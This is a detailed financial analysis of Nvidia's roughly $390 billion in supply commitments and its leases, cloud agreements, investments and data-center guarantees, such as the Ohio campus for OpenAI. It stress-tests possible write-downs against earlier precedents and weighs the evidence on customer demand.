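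In 2022, Nvidia's revenue from gaming chips fell 44% in one quarter, shortly before it was due to launch a new generation. The upcoming launch made the fall in demand more costly, because customers would soon have little reason to buy the old chips at full price. Nvidia took charges of $1.34 billion in the quarter to July, mainly for inventory, and $702 million in the quarter to October, when it had also lowered its expectations for data center sales in China. About half of the inventory charges were for goods it had ordered but not yet received.

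In fiscal 2023, Nvidia set aside about $2.2 billion for excess inventory and orders. It released about $0.7 billion during that year and the next, equal to 31% of that amount. Some of the releases will have been for goods it wrote down in other years, so the recovery on the 2022 charges alone was probably smaller.

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with US limits on exports to China. In April 2025, the US government began to require a license to export it there. Chinese customers still wanted the chip, but Nvidia could no longer deliver it. Nvidia first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, then recorded $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials.

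The July 10-Q gives a range for how much of this charge was for undelivered goods. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia's total provisions were about $2.3 billion for inventory it already had and $3.0 billion for purchase obligations. At most $2.3 billion of the H20 charge could have been for inventory, so between $2.2 billion and $3.0 billion must have been for purchase obligations.

Nvidia recovered very little. It released $180 million after selling H20 chips to a customer outside China. The US government later granted some licenses, but Chinese restrictions blocked most of the licensed sales, which had brought in only about $50 million by October 2025, according to Game Industry Library's summary of that quarter's filing. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2026 with another chip, the H200, when Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of fiscal 2027 and afterwards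 shipped only a fraction of what its licenses allowed.

Cisco wrote off money in 2001 and Nvidia did in 2022, both after demand fell. They recovered more than Nvidia did when it lost its main market for a specialized chip, but most of the money they wrote off still seems to have been lost for good.

### If Nvidia could not use 10% or 25% of the purchases

The stress test below illustrates assumed losses and is not a forecast. In it, Nvidia pays the full $390 billion, can't use or resell part of what it buys, and records the whole loss in one quarter. Net income before the loss is $65.3 billion, the figure Nvidia reported for the October quarter.

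| Share unusable | Loss before tax | As a share of quarterly net income | Loss after tax | Result for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $39 billion | 60% | $33 billion | $33 billion profit |
| 25% | $97.5 billion | 149% | $81 billion | $16 billion loss |

The after-tax column assumes that Nvidia could deduct the loss at 16.5%, its effective tax rate in the first half of the year. The after-tax loss is the fairer comparison with net income, which is also measured after tax. On that basis, Nvidia would lose half of one quarter's profit in the 10% case and about 1.25 times a quarter's profit in the 25% case.

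These results are too mild in one respect, because whatever left Nvidia with unwanted parts would probably also reduce its sales. If revenue fell 30%, as Cisco's did, and the gross margin and operating expenses stayed the same, net income before the write-down would be about $43 billion. After the write-down, Nvidia would earn about $10 billion in the 10% case and lose about $38 billion in the 25% case.

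Both larger precedents point to the 10% case. The part of the H20 charge that covered purchase obligations equaled 7–10% of Nvidia's roughly $31 billion in supply commitments in mid-2025. Cisco's write-down equaled a third of its revenue in the previous quarter, and a third of Nvidia's October-quarter revenue is $39 billion, or 10% of its $390 billion in commitments.

Nvidia also loses money on excess parts in good times. In the first half of fiscal 2027, its provisions for inventory and purchase obligations, minus releases, were about 4% of its cost of revenue. At that rate, $390 billion of purchases would lead to about $16 billion of losses over several years, even without a shock. Nvidia's usual gross margin already includes losses at this rate.

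A loss of 25% could happen without a collapse in sales, because Nvidia made the commitments expecting growth. Its forecast for the January quarter implies a cost of revenue of about $37 billion over 14 weeks, or $138 billion a year. If sales then stopped growing, Nvidia would use about $312 billion of goods by January 2029. If suppliers delivered everything by then, as the July payment schedule roughly suggests, about $78 billion of goods, or 20% of the total, would be left over.

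To use all $390 billion by that date, Nvidia would need sales about 18% above the January quarter's pace in fiscal 2028, and another 18% growth in fiscal 2029. Nvidia forecasts fiscal 2028 sales more than 50% above that pace, so sales could fall well short of the forecast before the commitments exceeded what it could use.

The calculation makes Nvidia's position look better in one respect, because not all of its cost of revenue goes on goods it has already committed to buy, but worse in another, because some contracts run past January 2029 and Nvidia could defer some deliveries or use leftover parts later. It also assumes that Nvidia has ordered the right mix of parts, but a surplus of memory doesn't make up for a shortage of substrates.

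Nvidia could afford the 25% case. It would record the loss at once but pay its suppliers over several years. Its operations generated $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, mostly through share repurchases that it can suspend at any time. The $97.5 billion equals about three and a half quarters of shareholder payouts at that rate. With that much surplus supply, Nvidia would also stop placing new orders, which would hurt its suppliers further.

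### The dispute over excess supply

Critics worry first about the pace, since commitments grew nearly eightfold in a year while revenue doubled. In mid-2025, commitments were about 2.4 times quarterly cost of revenue, so Nvidia had only a few quarters of purchases at stake when it lost the H20 market. They are now more than 13 times quarterly cost of revenue, so a mistaken forecast could hurt Nvidia for much longer.

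The annual product cycle adds to the risk, because Nvidia has to order parts for products it has not yet launched. In the July 10-Q, Nvidia warned that customers may postpone buying new products because they lack data center space or money, or may adopt new technology more slowly than it expects. With the next product only a year away, a delay of two or three quarters can leave Nvidia with parts for systems that customers would rather skip.

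Venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) argued in August that Nvidia was also doing more to finance its sales. Customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and receivables had reached $63 billion. Revenue from hyperscalers had grown 13% in the quarter, while revenue from other data center customers, many of them less creditworthy, had grown 25%. If those customers ran short of money, Nvidia could lose sales and be left with unsold parts at the same time, as happened to Cisco.

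Results from the October quarter weaken part of this argument. Hyperscaler revenue grew 23% and revenue from the other group grew 18%, based on figures in secwatch.observer's summary and the July 10-Q. Tunguz's total of $581 billion for Nvidia's "stack" of obligations and investments also includes guarantees, leases and equity stakes, so it is a poor guide to how much Nvidia could lose on unwanted components.

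Nvidia replies that it is short of supply, not customers. Huang gave the same explanation in August for forecasting only 70% growth, according to Fortune. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* concluded that the forecast could be conservative if suppliers expanded faster than expected.

This is good evidence about the next year but much weaker evidence about fiscal 2029, for which Nvidia had already committed $88 billion by July. Shortages can also exaggerate demand, because customers who expect to receive only part of what they order have reason to order more than they need, or to place the same order with several suppliers and cancel some later. Cisco also had a long queue of orders in 2000. Nvidia wrote in July that it secures critical inputs "when we have visibility into customer demand", but how reliable that visibility is depends on how firmly customers have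 committed to buying.

Nvidia also argues that it can use the same supplies for several products, because its commitments cover both current and future architectures. Its eventual H20 charge was $1 billion less than it had warned, which shows that this is at least partly true. Reuse is easiest before production starts. TSMC can make different processors on the same 3nm line, but it can't turn a finished wafer into another chip. High-bandwidth memory changes from one generation to the next, and a substrate has to match the size and wiring of its package.

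Reserved capacity is therefore safer than finished parts when Nvidia makes its annual product changes. Nvidia's agreement with Kinsus, for example, reserves manufacturing capacity for Nvidia's accelerated computing platforms in general. But flexible capacity doesn't protect Nvidia if total demand falls and it needs fewer chips of every kind. If its contracts include take-or-pay minimums, it could then owe money for idle production lines and have nothing to resell.

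Nvidia wasn't accumulating unsold systems in July. Its stock of finished goods had fallen from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion in six months. Raw materials had tripled over the same period, from $3.8 billion to $11.3 billion, as one would expect if Nvidia were buying early for a large increase in production. But materials would also build up early in a glut, because parts keep arriving for a while after customers start to hesitate. An increase in finished goods without a matching increase in sales would be more worrying.

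## Nvidia's other promises: leases, cloud contracts, guarantees and investments

Nvidia has also promised money to landlords, cloud companies and start-ups, and agreed to cover some customers' rent if they can't pay. None of this is in the $390 billion, but much of it helps customers buy the hardware that Nvidia's suppliers will make. The table uses the breakdown in Nvidia's finance notes for the July quarter.

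| Promise | Who would receive the money | Amount in July ($ billion) | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service agreements | Cloud companies that rent computing capacity to Nvidia | 29 | Mostly fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2031 |
| Leases for Nvidia's own use | Data center landlords | 25 | 80% after January 2031 |
| Leases Nvidia expects to pass on | Data center landlords | 20 | 85% after January 2031 |
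| AI cloud agreements | Neoclouds with unsold capacity | 36 | From fiscal 2028 |
| Equity investments | AI labs and other private companies, in return for shares | 25 | 72% by January 2027 |
| Guarantees | Landlords whose tenants default | At most 108.5 | Only after a default |

By October, leases and cloud service agreements had grown 38%, from $74 billion to $102 billion. The $74 billion includes both kinds of lease but not the AI cloud agreements.

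Under the cloud service agreements, Nvidia rents computing capacity to develop its own AI models, such as Nemotron, and its software for self-driving cars. The leases for its own use cover buildings where it will design and test products. They run for up to 20 years, and some don't begin until fiscal 2033. The $25 billion includes only leases that haven't started. Under US accounting rules, a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet when the landlord makes the building available.

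Nvidia doesn't plan to occupy the buildings covered by the other $20 billion of leases. The leases run for about 15 years, and Nvidia expects to reassign them to other companies. If that takes longer than planned, Nvidia will have to pay the rent in the meantime.

The $25 billion for equity investments is money Nvidia has agreed to invest but hasn't yet paid, and some of it depends on conditions. Nvidia already held $99 billion of equity investments in July. Those holdings can lose value, but Nvidia doesn't owe anyone money for them.

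Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion to $118 billion in the October quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Of the total, $105 billion is for a single site in Ohio. The other guarantees therefore nearly quadrupled in the quarter, from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

The $3.5 billion covered what Nvidia calls "land, power and shell" for neoclouds, meaning the site, its electricity supply and the building without the computers. Nvidia pays the landlord if the neocloud defaults on its lease. The neoclouds had put $712 million in escrow with a third party, enough to cover about a fifth of Nvidia's maximum loss. Nvidia's exposure also falls as they pay their rent over five to seven years.

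### How a minimum payment helps a neocloud borrow

A neocloud may have interested customers but too few long-term contracts to satisfy a lender. In the July quarter, Nvidia began offering some neoclouds a take-or-pay commitment. Kress described it in August as a guarantee to pay for a minimum portion of a data center's capacity, Fortune reported.

Suppose a neocloud wants to buy $1 billion of Nvidia systems and needs to borrow $600 million of that. Repaying the loan over six years at 8% interest would cost about $130 million a year. Nvidia agrees to buy up to $150 million a year of the neocloud's unsold capacity for those six years. Even if the neocloud never finds another customer, Nvidia's payments would cover the loan and leave about $20 million a year toward electricity and other running costs, so the lender can expect to get most or all of its money back.

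The neocloud takes the loan and buys the systems. Nvidia records $1 billion in revenue and, at a 75% margin, $750 million in gross profit. It also takes on a new commitment of $150 million a year for six years, or $900 million in total.

What Nvidia pays or receives depends on how much capacity the neocloud sells to others. The table assumes that each dollar of outside sales reduces Nvidia's obligation by a dollar and that Nvidia receives 20% of any revenue above the minimum. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

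| Sales to other customers | Nvidia pays the neocloud | Nvidia's share of revenue | Neocloud keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 50 | 350 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

At best, Nvidia would collect $300 million over six years on top of its profit from the sale. At worst, it would pay $900 million, which is more than that profit, but it would receive computing capacity in return.

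Nvidia's agreements with neoclouds, described in its July 10-Q, typically last six years. A neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to someone who pays more. Nvidia's commitment falls as other customers, or Nvidia's own researchers, use the capacity. Nvidia receives a share of the neocloud's revenue only "if certain criteria are met", and it hasn't published the percentage.

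In financial terms, the neocloud has a put option, the right to sell something at an agreed price. It will use that right when it can't get a better price elsewhere, so Nvidia is most likely to pay when computing capacity is plentiful and cheap. The capacity may then be worth less than Nvidia pays for it.

Nvidia could use some of this capacity for research, but perhaps not all. Its commitments under these agreements reach $8 billion in fiscal 2029. In the July quarter it spent $7.1 billion on research and development, a rate of about $28 billion a year, and much of that went to staff. It has separately committed to $7 billion of cloud services for research in fiscal 2029. Nvidia warned in the 10-Q that it may be unable to use or resell everything it has agreed to buy.

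### The Portsmouth guarantees

Nearly all of the guarantees are for a campus at the former Portsmouth plant site in Piketon, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build nine data centers there, and an OpenAI affiliate will lease them for 20 years. Together, the data centers will supply about 4.25 gigawatts to computing equipment.

A landlord on this scale needs to be confident that its tenant will still be paying in the 2040s. OpenAI apparently doesn't have a strong enough credit rating for that on its own, since Nvidia's guarantees end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory rating. Nvidia signed the guarantees in August 2026, after the July quarter ended, but included them in that quarter's total.

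The arrangement works as follows:

1. SB Energy finishes a data center, and OpenAI's lease on it begins.
2. Nvidia's guarantee for that building takes effect. Nvidia expects this to happen for the first building in fiscal 2029.
3. OpenAI pays rent, and Nvidia's exposure falls over the 20 years.
4. If OpenAI defaults in certain ways, Nvidia has to pay. It can also take over the lease, require the landlord to look for another tenant, or start a sale.
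5. Nvidia can then seek repayment from OpenAI, which has agreed to reimburse it for certain losses.

OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, it probably couldn't repay Nvidia either. A replacement tenant would protect Nvidia better, but Nvidia warned that it might not find one on acceptable terms.

The guarantees cover defined portions of the lease and power payments, up to a total of $105 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* calls the deal a residual value guaranty, which normally means a promise that an asset will still be worth a certain amount. The two descriptions may be compatible, because if OpenAI left and a new tenant paid less, Nvidia might have to cover the difference. Its loss would then depend on the market for data centers at the time.

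Even if every building opens, Nvidia's exposure may never reach the full $105 billion. Suppose the nine guarantees are equal, one takes effect every six months, and each shrinks evenly over 20 years. When the last one took effect, the total would be about $95 billion, because the earlier ones would already have shrunk. Six years later it would be about $63 billion.

In exchange, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of hardware there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 72%, that would be $108 billion to $144 billion in gross profit, more than the maximum payment under the guarantees. But OpenAI might have bought much of this hardware for another site anyway, so the guarantees may add less than this to Nvidia's profit. Nvidia has also already signed the guarantees, and the revenue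 could fall short of its estimate.

Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the same site. If it promised the same amount per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion to its maximum exposure.

### When Nvidia becomes liable

In November, Kress explained the conditions attached to Nvidia's financing agreements. The partner has to secure financing and deploy the capacity, and the capacity has to pass acceptance, which normally means the customer has tested it and agreed that it works.

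Under these conditions, if a neocloud can't raise money or obtain electricity and its project never gets built, Nvidia loses a sale but doesn't have to pay for the site. The conditions don't protect Nvidia if a tenant moves in, accepts the equipment and stops paying three years later. Nvidia's potential liabilities will therefore grow as data centers open, and each opening will also add to the supply of computing capacity.

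Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That is mildly reassuring about the guarantees for neoclouds, but it has no bearing on the Ohio site, because OpenAI has no lease in effect there to default on.

### Why the published totals disagree

Commentators have added these promises to Nvidia's supply commitments in several ways. Each total includes different items, although the totals look like updates to a single figure.

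| Total | Source | Balance date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $366 billion | Nvidia | July | Supply ($279 billion), cloud services ($29 billion), leases for its own use ($25 billion), equity commitments ($25 billion), capital spending ($8 billion) |
| About $500 billion | Coverage in August | July | Probably supply, all leases, both kinds of cloud agreement and guarantees ($497.5 billion) |
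| $581 billion | Tunguz | July | Supply, guarantees, leases and $101 billion of equity |
| $530 billion | Tom's Hardware | July | Nvidia's $366 billion, AI cloud agreements ($36 billion), leases to pass on ($20 billion), guarantees ($108.5 billion) |
| $540 billion | Shilov | October | Supply ($390 billion) and $150 billion of other promises |

The breakdown of the $500 billion is an inference from the arithmetic. That total is separate from the preliminary agreements Nvidia signed in the same month with several large investors, with the aim of raising more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The investors would provide that money, although Nvidia may choose to bear part of the risk on some projects by supporting the equipment's resale value.

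Tunguz's total is the largest because it includes shares that Nvidia already owns. Without them it would be $480 billion. Supply commitments and guarantees account for $387.5 billion of that. The remaining amount, about $92 billion, is more than all of Nvidia's leases but less than its leases and cloud contracts combined, so Tunguz may have left out some of the cloud contracts.

Shilov's $540 billion can't include everything either, because supply commitments, leases and cloud services, and guarantees alone total $610 billion. The $150 billion beyond supply commitments could be the $102 billion of leases and cloud services plus $48 billion of AI cloud agreements, equity commitments and capital spending. It could also be the $118 billion of guarantees plus $32 billion of equity commitments and capital spending. Both breakdowns are close enough to the July figures to be plausible.

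Either way, the $10 billion difference between $530 billion and $540 billion understates how much Nvidia's promises grew. Counted on the same basis as the $530 billion, the October total would be at least $610 billion, before adding AI cloud agreements, equity commitments and capital spending.

A similar mismatch probably explains why Tom's Hardware overstated the rise in supply commitments in the July quarter, which was $160 billion. Subtracting April's $119 billion of supply commitments from July's $366 billion of commitments of all kinds gives $247 billion, but this treats every lease, cloud contract and equity commitment in Nvidia's main table as new supply.

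### Why a maximum guarantee is not a debt

Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments and $118 billion in guarantees can't simply be added together to find what it owes. Nvidia expects to pay nearly all of the supply commitments, whether or not anything goes wrong. The guarantees are like co-signing a friend's lease, in that Nvidia has to pay only if the other party doesn't, and it expects to pay little or none of that amount.

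If there were a 20% chance that OpenAI would default while the full $105 billion was outstanding, and Nvidia would recover half of the money from a new tenant, the expected loss would be $10.5 billion. These percentages are invented, and the true ones could be much higher or lower, but any reasonable estimate of the expected loss would be well below the full $105 billion.

Supply commitments and guarantees also differ in what Nvidia gets for its money. Nvidia can turn the memory it buys from a memory maker into a product and sell it at a profit. If it has to pay under a guarantee, it covers somebody else's rent and gets at most a building it didn't plan to use or a claim on a failed tenant.

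Some of the maximum amounts may also be mutually exclusive. If a neocloud went bankrupt and shut down its data center, Nvidia might have to pay under a lease guarantee, but it would presumably no longer have to buy computing capacity there. The sum of the maximums therefore overstates even the worst case.

An expected loss would understate the danger in a bad year, though. Listing each promise with the event that would trigger it is more useful for judging that danger than adding the promises up.

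### The charge of circular financing

Critics say that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers before the crash of 2001 and lost money when those customers failed. Applied to Nvidia, the argument has four premises:

1. Nvidia gives some customers money or credit.
2. They use it to buy Nvidia hardware.
3. They couldn't buy as much without it.
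4. The people and businesses that use AI won't pay enough to cover the cost.

If all four are true, Nvidia's revenue overstates lasting demand, and the supply commitments it made to support further growth are too large.

Nvidia financially supports some of its customers. In the six months to July, it spent $42.4 billion on shares and other equity securities, equal to 24% of its revenue. That percentage is a rough upper limit on the share of revenue that could have been this money returning to Nvidia, because not every company it invested in buys its hardware, and those that do also spend money on staff, buildings and electricity.

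Nvidia attributed the slower customer payments that Tunguz criticized to large agreements with investment-grade customers, whose credit ratings indicate a low risk of default. It gives some of them between 90 days and a year to pay. This is a form of lending and delays Nvidia's cash, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia is supporting financially weak buyers.

Two of the structures explicitly tie Nvidia's support to purchases of its hardware. Neoclouds buy Nvidia systems under the same deal in which Nvidia promises them a minimum payment, and the Ohio campus must use Nvidia hardware almost exclusively. The link is harder to trace for equity investments, because a start-up can mix Nvidia's money with its other funds.

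However, "circular" is a misleading word for guarantees and minimum payments. When a neocloud borrows to buy hardware, Nvidia receives the lender's money and pays out none of its own at that point, but it takes on a risk in exchange for the sale. If Nvidia later pays more for capacity than it is worth, US accounting rules would generally require it to subtract the excess from revenue.

Nvidia comes close to conceding that these customers would buy less without its support. It wrote that many neoclouds and AI labs are growing faster "than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". But it doesn't expect hyperscalers to need this support, and they provided 56% of data center revenue in the October quarter. Kress said in August that AI labs would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. These figures overlap because AI labs also rent from hyperscalers,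 but most of Nvidia's sales still don't appear to depend directly on its support.

That leaves the question of whether users will pay enough. Nvidia offers two arguments that don't depend on taking its own forecasts on trust.

One is that independent lenders and investors judge every deal on its merits. This is good evidence when they would lose money if customers didn't appear, but much weaker when Nvidia has promised to cover the loss. In the invented example, the minimum payment was enough to repay the loan, so a sensible lender could approve it by mainly judging Nvidia, without believing in the neocloud. The neocloud's own $400 million would be a better sign of confidence, since the minimum payment doesn't protect it.

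Nvidia hasn't published how much of each loan the minimum covers, which an outsider would need to know to judge the lenders' approval. If the minimum covers a third of the loan, lenders are taking most of the risk and their approval means a lot, but if it covers the whole loan, their approval adds almost nothing to Nvidia's own opinion.

Nvidia also argues that its hardware can be redeployed. Kress called the platform "fungible and durable", meaning that if one customer changed its plans, another could use the same systems. Rising rents for older Hopper chips support this. If one neocloud failed in the current market, others would probably want its equipment.

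Redeployment works much less well when many customers cut back together. It would also be difficult for a site as large as the one in Ohio, because few companies could take over several gigawatts, and most of those would have the same problems. Nvidia's argument therefore holds if one customer fails, but not if the whole market shrinks.

Nvidia has helped some customers buy sooner, or buy more, than lenders would have allowed on those customers' credit alone, and its sales to them are weaker evidence of demand than its sales to Microsoft or Google. This also matters when using the $390 billion to judge future demand, because Nvidia presumably placed some of those orders on behalf of customers it was supporting. However, the figures don't support the strongest claim, that Nvidia's sales are its own money going around in a circle.

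### Why the losses could arrive together

Banks use the term wrong-way risk for an exposure that grows as the other party becomes less able to pay. Nvidia's guarantees and minimum payments have this property, as do its supply commitments.

Suppose revenue at several AI labs falls well short of their plans. They rent less capacity, so neoclouds have more left unsold and Nvidia has to start buying it. Some labs and neoclouds miss rent payments, and landlords call on Nvidia's guarantees. With idle data centers available, few companies want to lease another one, so Nvidia finds it hard to replace the tenants. Those companies also have little reason to order new systems while they can rent existing ones cheaply. Meanwhile, memory and processors that Nvidia ordered two years earlier keep arriving.

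Nvidia could increase one loss by trying to limit another. If it resold unused capacity from neoclouds, it would push rents down further and compete with its own customers. If it used the capacity for research, it might need less from the cloud companies it already has contracts with but would still have to pay them.

The size of the problem depends on when it happens. The table shows a bad fiscal 2029, using the July schedule and assumptions meant to illustrate the scale, not to forecast it.

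| Promise or holding | Assumption | Loss or payment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply due that year | Nvidia can't use or resell 25% of $88 billion | 22 |
| AI cloud agreements | Nvidia has to buy all the capacity | 8 |
| Leases to pass on | Nobody takes them over | 1 |
| Ohio guarantees | Nvidia pays a year of one building's guarantee | About 0.6 |
| Equity investments | The $99 billion held in July falls by half | About 50 |

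The guarantees are the smallest item, despite the attention they have received, because Nvidia expects only the first Ohio building to open by then. The largest is the fall in the value of the shares it holds. That fall wouldn't require any payment, but it would reduce reported profit, much as gains on equity investments have increased it. Those gains made up about a sixth of Nvidia's income before tax in the six months to July. Nvidia might not be able to sell the shares before they fell, because in July about $37 billion of its roughly $48 billion in listed shares and related securities was under short-term restrictions on sale.

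The October balances would make some of these amounts larger, because Nvidia has added supply commitments, leases and guarantees. They wouldn't change the order much unless many more of the new promises fall due in fiscal 2029.

By the early 2030s, the guarantees could matter far more. If all nine Ohio buildings were open, guaranteed payments would be about $5 billion a year, assuming the $105 billion is spread evenly over 20 years. Nvidia could owe many times that if a default allowed the landlord to demand the remaining amount at once. The 10-Q mentions both ongoing lease costs and "substantial payments" but doesn't explain when each would apply.

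Most of Nvidia's current supply commitments will have ended before then, so the $390 billion and the full Ohio guarantees probably won't be outstanding together. But Nvidia will presumably have signed new supply contracts by then. If those are as large relative to its sales as the current ones, and OpenAI defaults, Nvidia could lose a major customer and be left with unwanted parts and years of guaranteed rent.

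## What hyperscalers and AI labs have promised to buy

Nvidia can use the parts it has ordered only if its customers keep buying. Those customers disclose much less about their purchases of Nvidia hardware than Nvidia does about its supplies. The evidence ranges from budgets that a company can change at any time to contracts that it has to pay even if it no longer needs the capacity. The table lists the evidence from weakest to firmest.

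| Evidence | What the buyer has done | What it loses by withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending plan | Told investors what it expects to spend on buildings and equipment | Perhaps some credibility with investors |
| Forecast given to Nvidia | Privately told Nvidia how much it expects to order | Possibly its place in the queue |
| Announced partnership | Published a goal, often in gigawatts, sometimes before agreeing on final terms | Any investment tied to the deal |
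| Purchase order | Asked for specific products at a set price and date | A deposit or fee, if the terms include one |
| Contract with a minimum payment | Promised a set amount, whether or not it uses the capacity | Whatever remains of the minimum |

The ranking reflects what a buyer is obliged to buy, which can differ from what it will probably buy. A hyperscaler's 2026 budget is not binding, but by November the company had presumably spent most of it. A lab's contract can run for many years and still be worth little if the lab runs out of money.

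### Capital spending by the largest clouds

The five largest hyperscalers are expected to make capital expenditures, which pay for long-lived assets such as data centers and servers, of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to the August transcript of NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Kress didn't give a source for the figures. Hyperscalers rarely publish a full budget that far ahead, so the 2027 figure is probably an estimate by analysts, who revise it after every round of company results.

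Most of this money goes to suppliers other than Nvidia. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was about $152 billion. If hyperscalers account for the same share of sales in the January quarter as in the October quarter, the total for the year will be about $219 billion, or 27% of the $800 billion. The rest pays for buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and other companies' AI chips. The percentage is approximate, because Nvidia may count more than five companies as hyperscalers.

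At the same 27%, hyperscaler spending of $1.3 trillion would bring Nvidia about $356 billion in fiscal 2028. Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth implies total revenue of about $741 billion, so its other customers would have to spend $385 billion, almost 90% more than this year. That is plausible, since Nvidia's revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises grew 195% in the year to October, according to secwatch.observer. But even if the hyperscalers spend everything they plan to, about half of the forecast revenue would have to come from other customers, many of which have weaker credit.

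Hyperscalers also commit to different parts of a data center at different times. Huang told analysts in August that companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. He put the full cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $60 billion, of which Nvidia's share could be about $40 billion. A hyperscaler can therefore sign for a site years in advance and leave the largest purchase until later. It has a strong reason to fill the site, because an empty data center earns nothing, but it could use another company's chips. Nvidia has to order memory for its own systems long before it knows whether the hyperscaler will buy them.

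Amazon's plan is the most specific that Nvidia has announced for a hyperscaler. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, is adding 2 million GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, from the October 2026 quarter through the July 2028 quarter, an average of 250,000 per quarter. Nvidia estimates that the Ohio campus will hold about 1.5 million GPUs with 4.25 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, Amazon's 2 million would need about 5.7 gigawatts.

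Kress presented the plan as an expanded partnership. It looks more like a delivery schedule than a general goal because it has a quantity and an end date. However, Nvidia hasn't disclosed how many of the 2 million Amazon has ordered or what Amazon would owe if it took fewer.

### Forecasts and purchase orders

Kress also said in August that customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year". She more likely meant that Nvidia's revenue would grow by roughly 100% than that its growth rate would double. Revenue was already doubling each year, so doubling the growth rate would mean an increase of about 200%. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026) also took the remark to mean growth of roughly 100%, as did an analyst on the call, whom Huang didn't correct.

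Growth of 100% would take fiscal 2028 revenue to about $847 billion, $106 billion more than Nvidia's forecast. Customers could therefore cut their plans by an eighth before Nvidia had to lower its forecast. That margin is smaller if some customers have exaggerated their needs to get a larger share of scarce supply.

Nvidia seems to have beaten an earlier revenue estimate. In November 2025, according to Longport, Kress said that Nvidia had $500 billion in "visibility" for revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin platforms, covering calendar 2025 and 2026. The term isn't an accounting measure and may mix orders with forecasts. Nvidia's data center revenue over nearly the same two years will come to about $586 billion if the January quarter meets its forecast, though that total includes some older products. But demand rose throughout those two years, so the result is a poor guide to how reliable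 customers' forecasts would be in a downturn.

By August, Nvidia had received orders for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker, but it didn't publish their value. Purchase orders should be firmer than other promises to buy, but in earlier annual reports Nvidia warned that customers could generally cancel, change or delay them at short notice and without penalty. If that is still typical, Nvidia has promised its suppliers more than its customers have promised it, and it bears the risk that customers will buy less, or later, than they ordered.

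Some customers have probably accepted stricter terms. The investment-grade customers that get longer to pay have signed large agreements for deliveries over several quarters, but Nvidia hasn't published what they would owe if they withdrew. During a shortage, having to go to the back of the queue may deter customers from cancelling more than a fee would. That deterrent disappears once supply is plentiful, when customers are also most likely to want to cancel.

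So far, hyperscalers have been taking deliveries quickly. Kerravala reported that they put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. In the October quarter, hyperscaler revenue grew faster than revenue from Nvidia's other data center customers. Nvidia had expected those other customers to provide most of that quarter's growth and hyperscaler growth to pick up in the January quarter. Customers who doubted their orders would have had reason to delay.

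### What the cloud backlog measures

Cloud companies had a combined backlog of more than $2 trillion in August, according to Nvidia. Customers owe this money to the cloud companies for services they haven't yet received, and the cloud companies don't owe any of it to Nvidia.

Many of these contracts include minimum payments, so the backlog is firmer evidence of demand than a spending plan. But it is hard to estimate Nvidia's sales from the backlog, which also includes storage, databases and business software. The price of AI capacity also covers electricity, staff and the cloud company's profit, and contracts may run for years. A cloud company can also meet some contracts with systems it already owns or chips of its own design.

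The five largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $2.1 trillion over 2026 and 2027, roughly as much as the whole backlog. They would need far more in sales than the backlog provides to recover this spending and cover running costs, so they must also be building for their own use or for customers who haven't signed yet. Meta, for example, builds mainly for its own products. The backlog supports part of the planned spending, but the rest depends on the companies' own forecasts.

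A few labs account for a large part of the backlog. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure, which would be an eighth of a $2 trillion backlog. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft's backlog would shrink, and Microsoft might then order less from Nvidia. The cloud backlog and the labs' announcements count some of the same purchases, so they are not fully independent evidence of demand.

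### What OpenAI and Anthropic have announced

Kress said in August that OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute. She described OpenAI as committed to deployments through 2030. Nvidia hasn't said how much of the 12 gigawatts is already running, how much is under contract and how much OpenAI only plans to use.

The total probably includes the 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, where Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's payments. If so, more than a third of the total won't begin to open until fiscal 2029. Some of the rest may come from a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts that the two companies announced in September 2025. Two months later, Nvidia warned shareholders that the letter might not lead to a final agreement. A gigawatt figure described as "planned" belongs with partnerships in the ranking, even if part of it is under firm contract.

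Nvidia is also providing credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts at another frontier lab. The lab secured other "substantial" Nvidia capacity without this help. Nvidia didn't name the lab. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, but Nvidia has invested in several labs. Much of this support may not have been in place by October. At the Ohio site's rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt, guarantees for 2 gigawatts would total about $49 billion. Nvidia's published total already included the Ohio guarantees in August, and it was only $9.5 billion higher in October. The terms could also be very different from those in Ohio.

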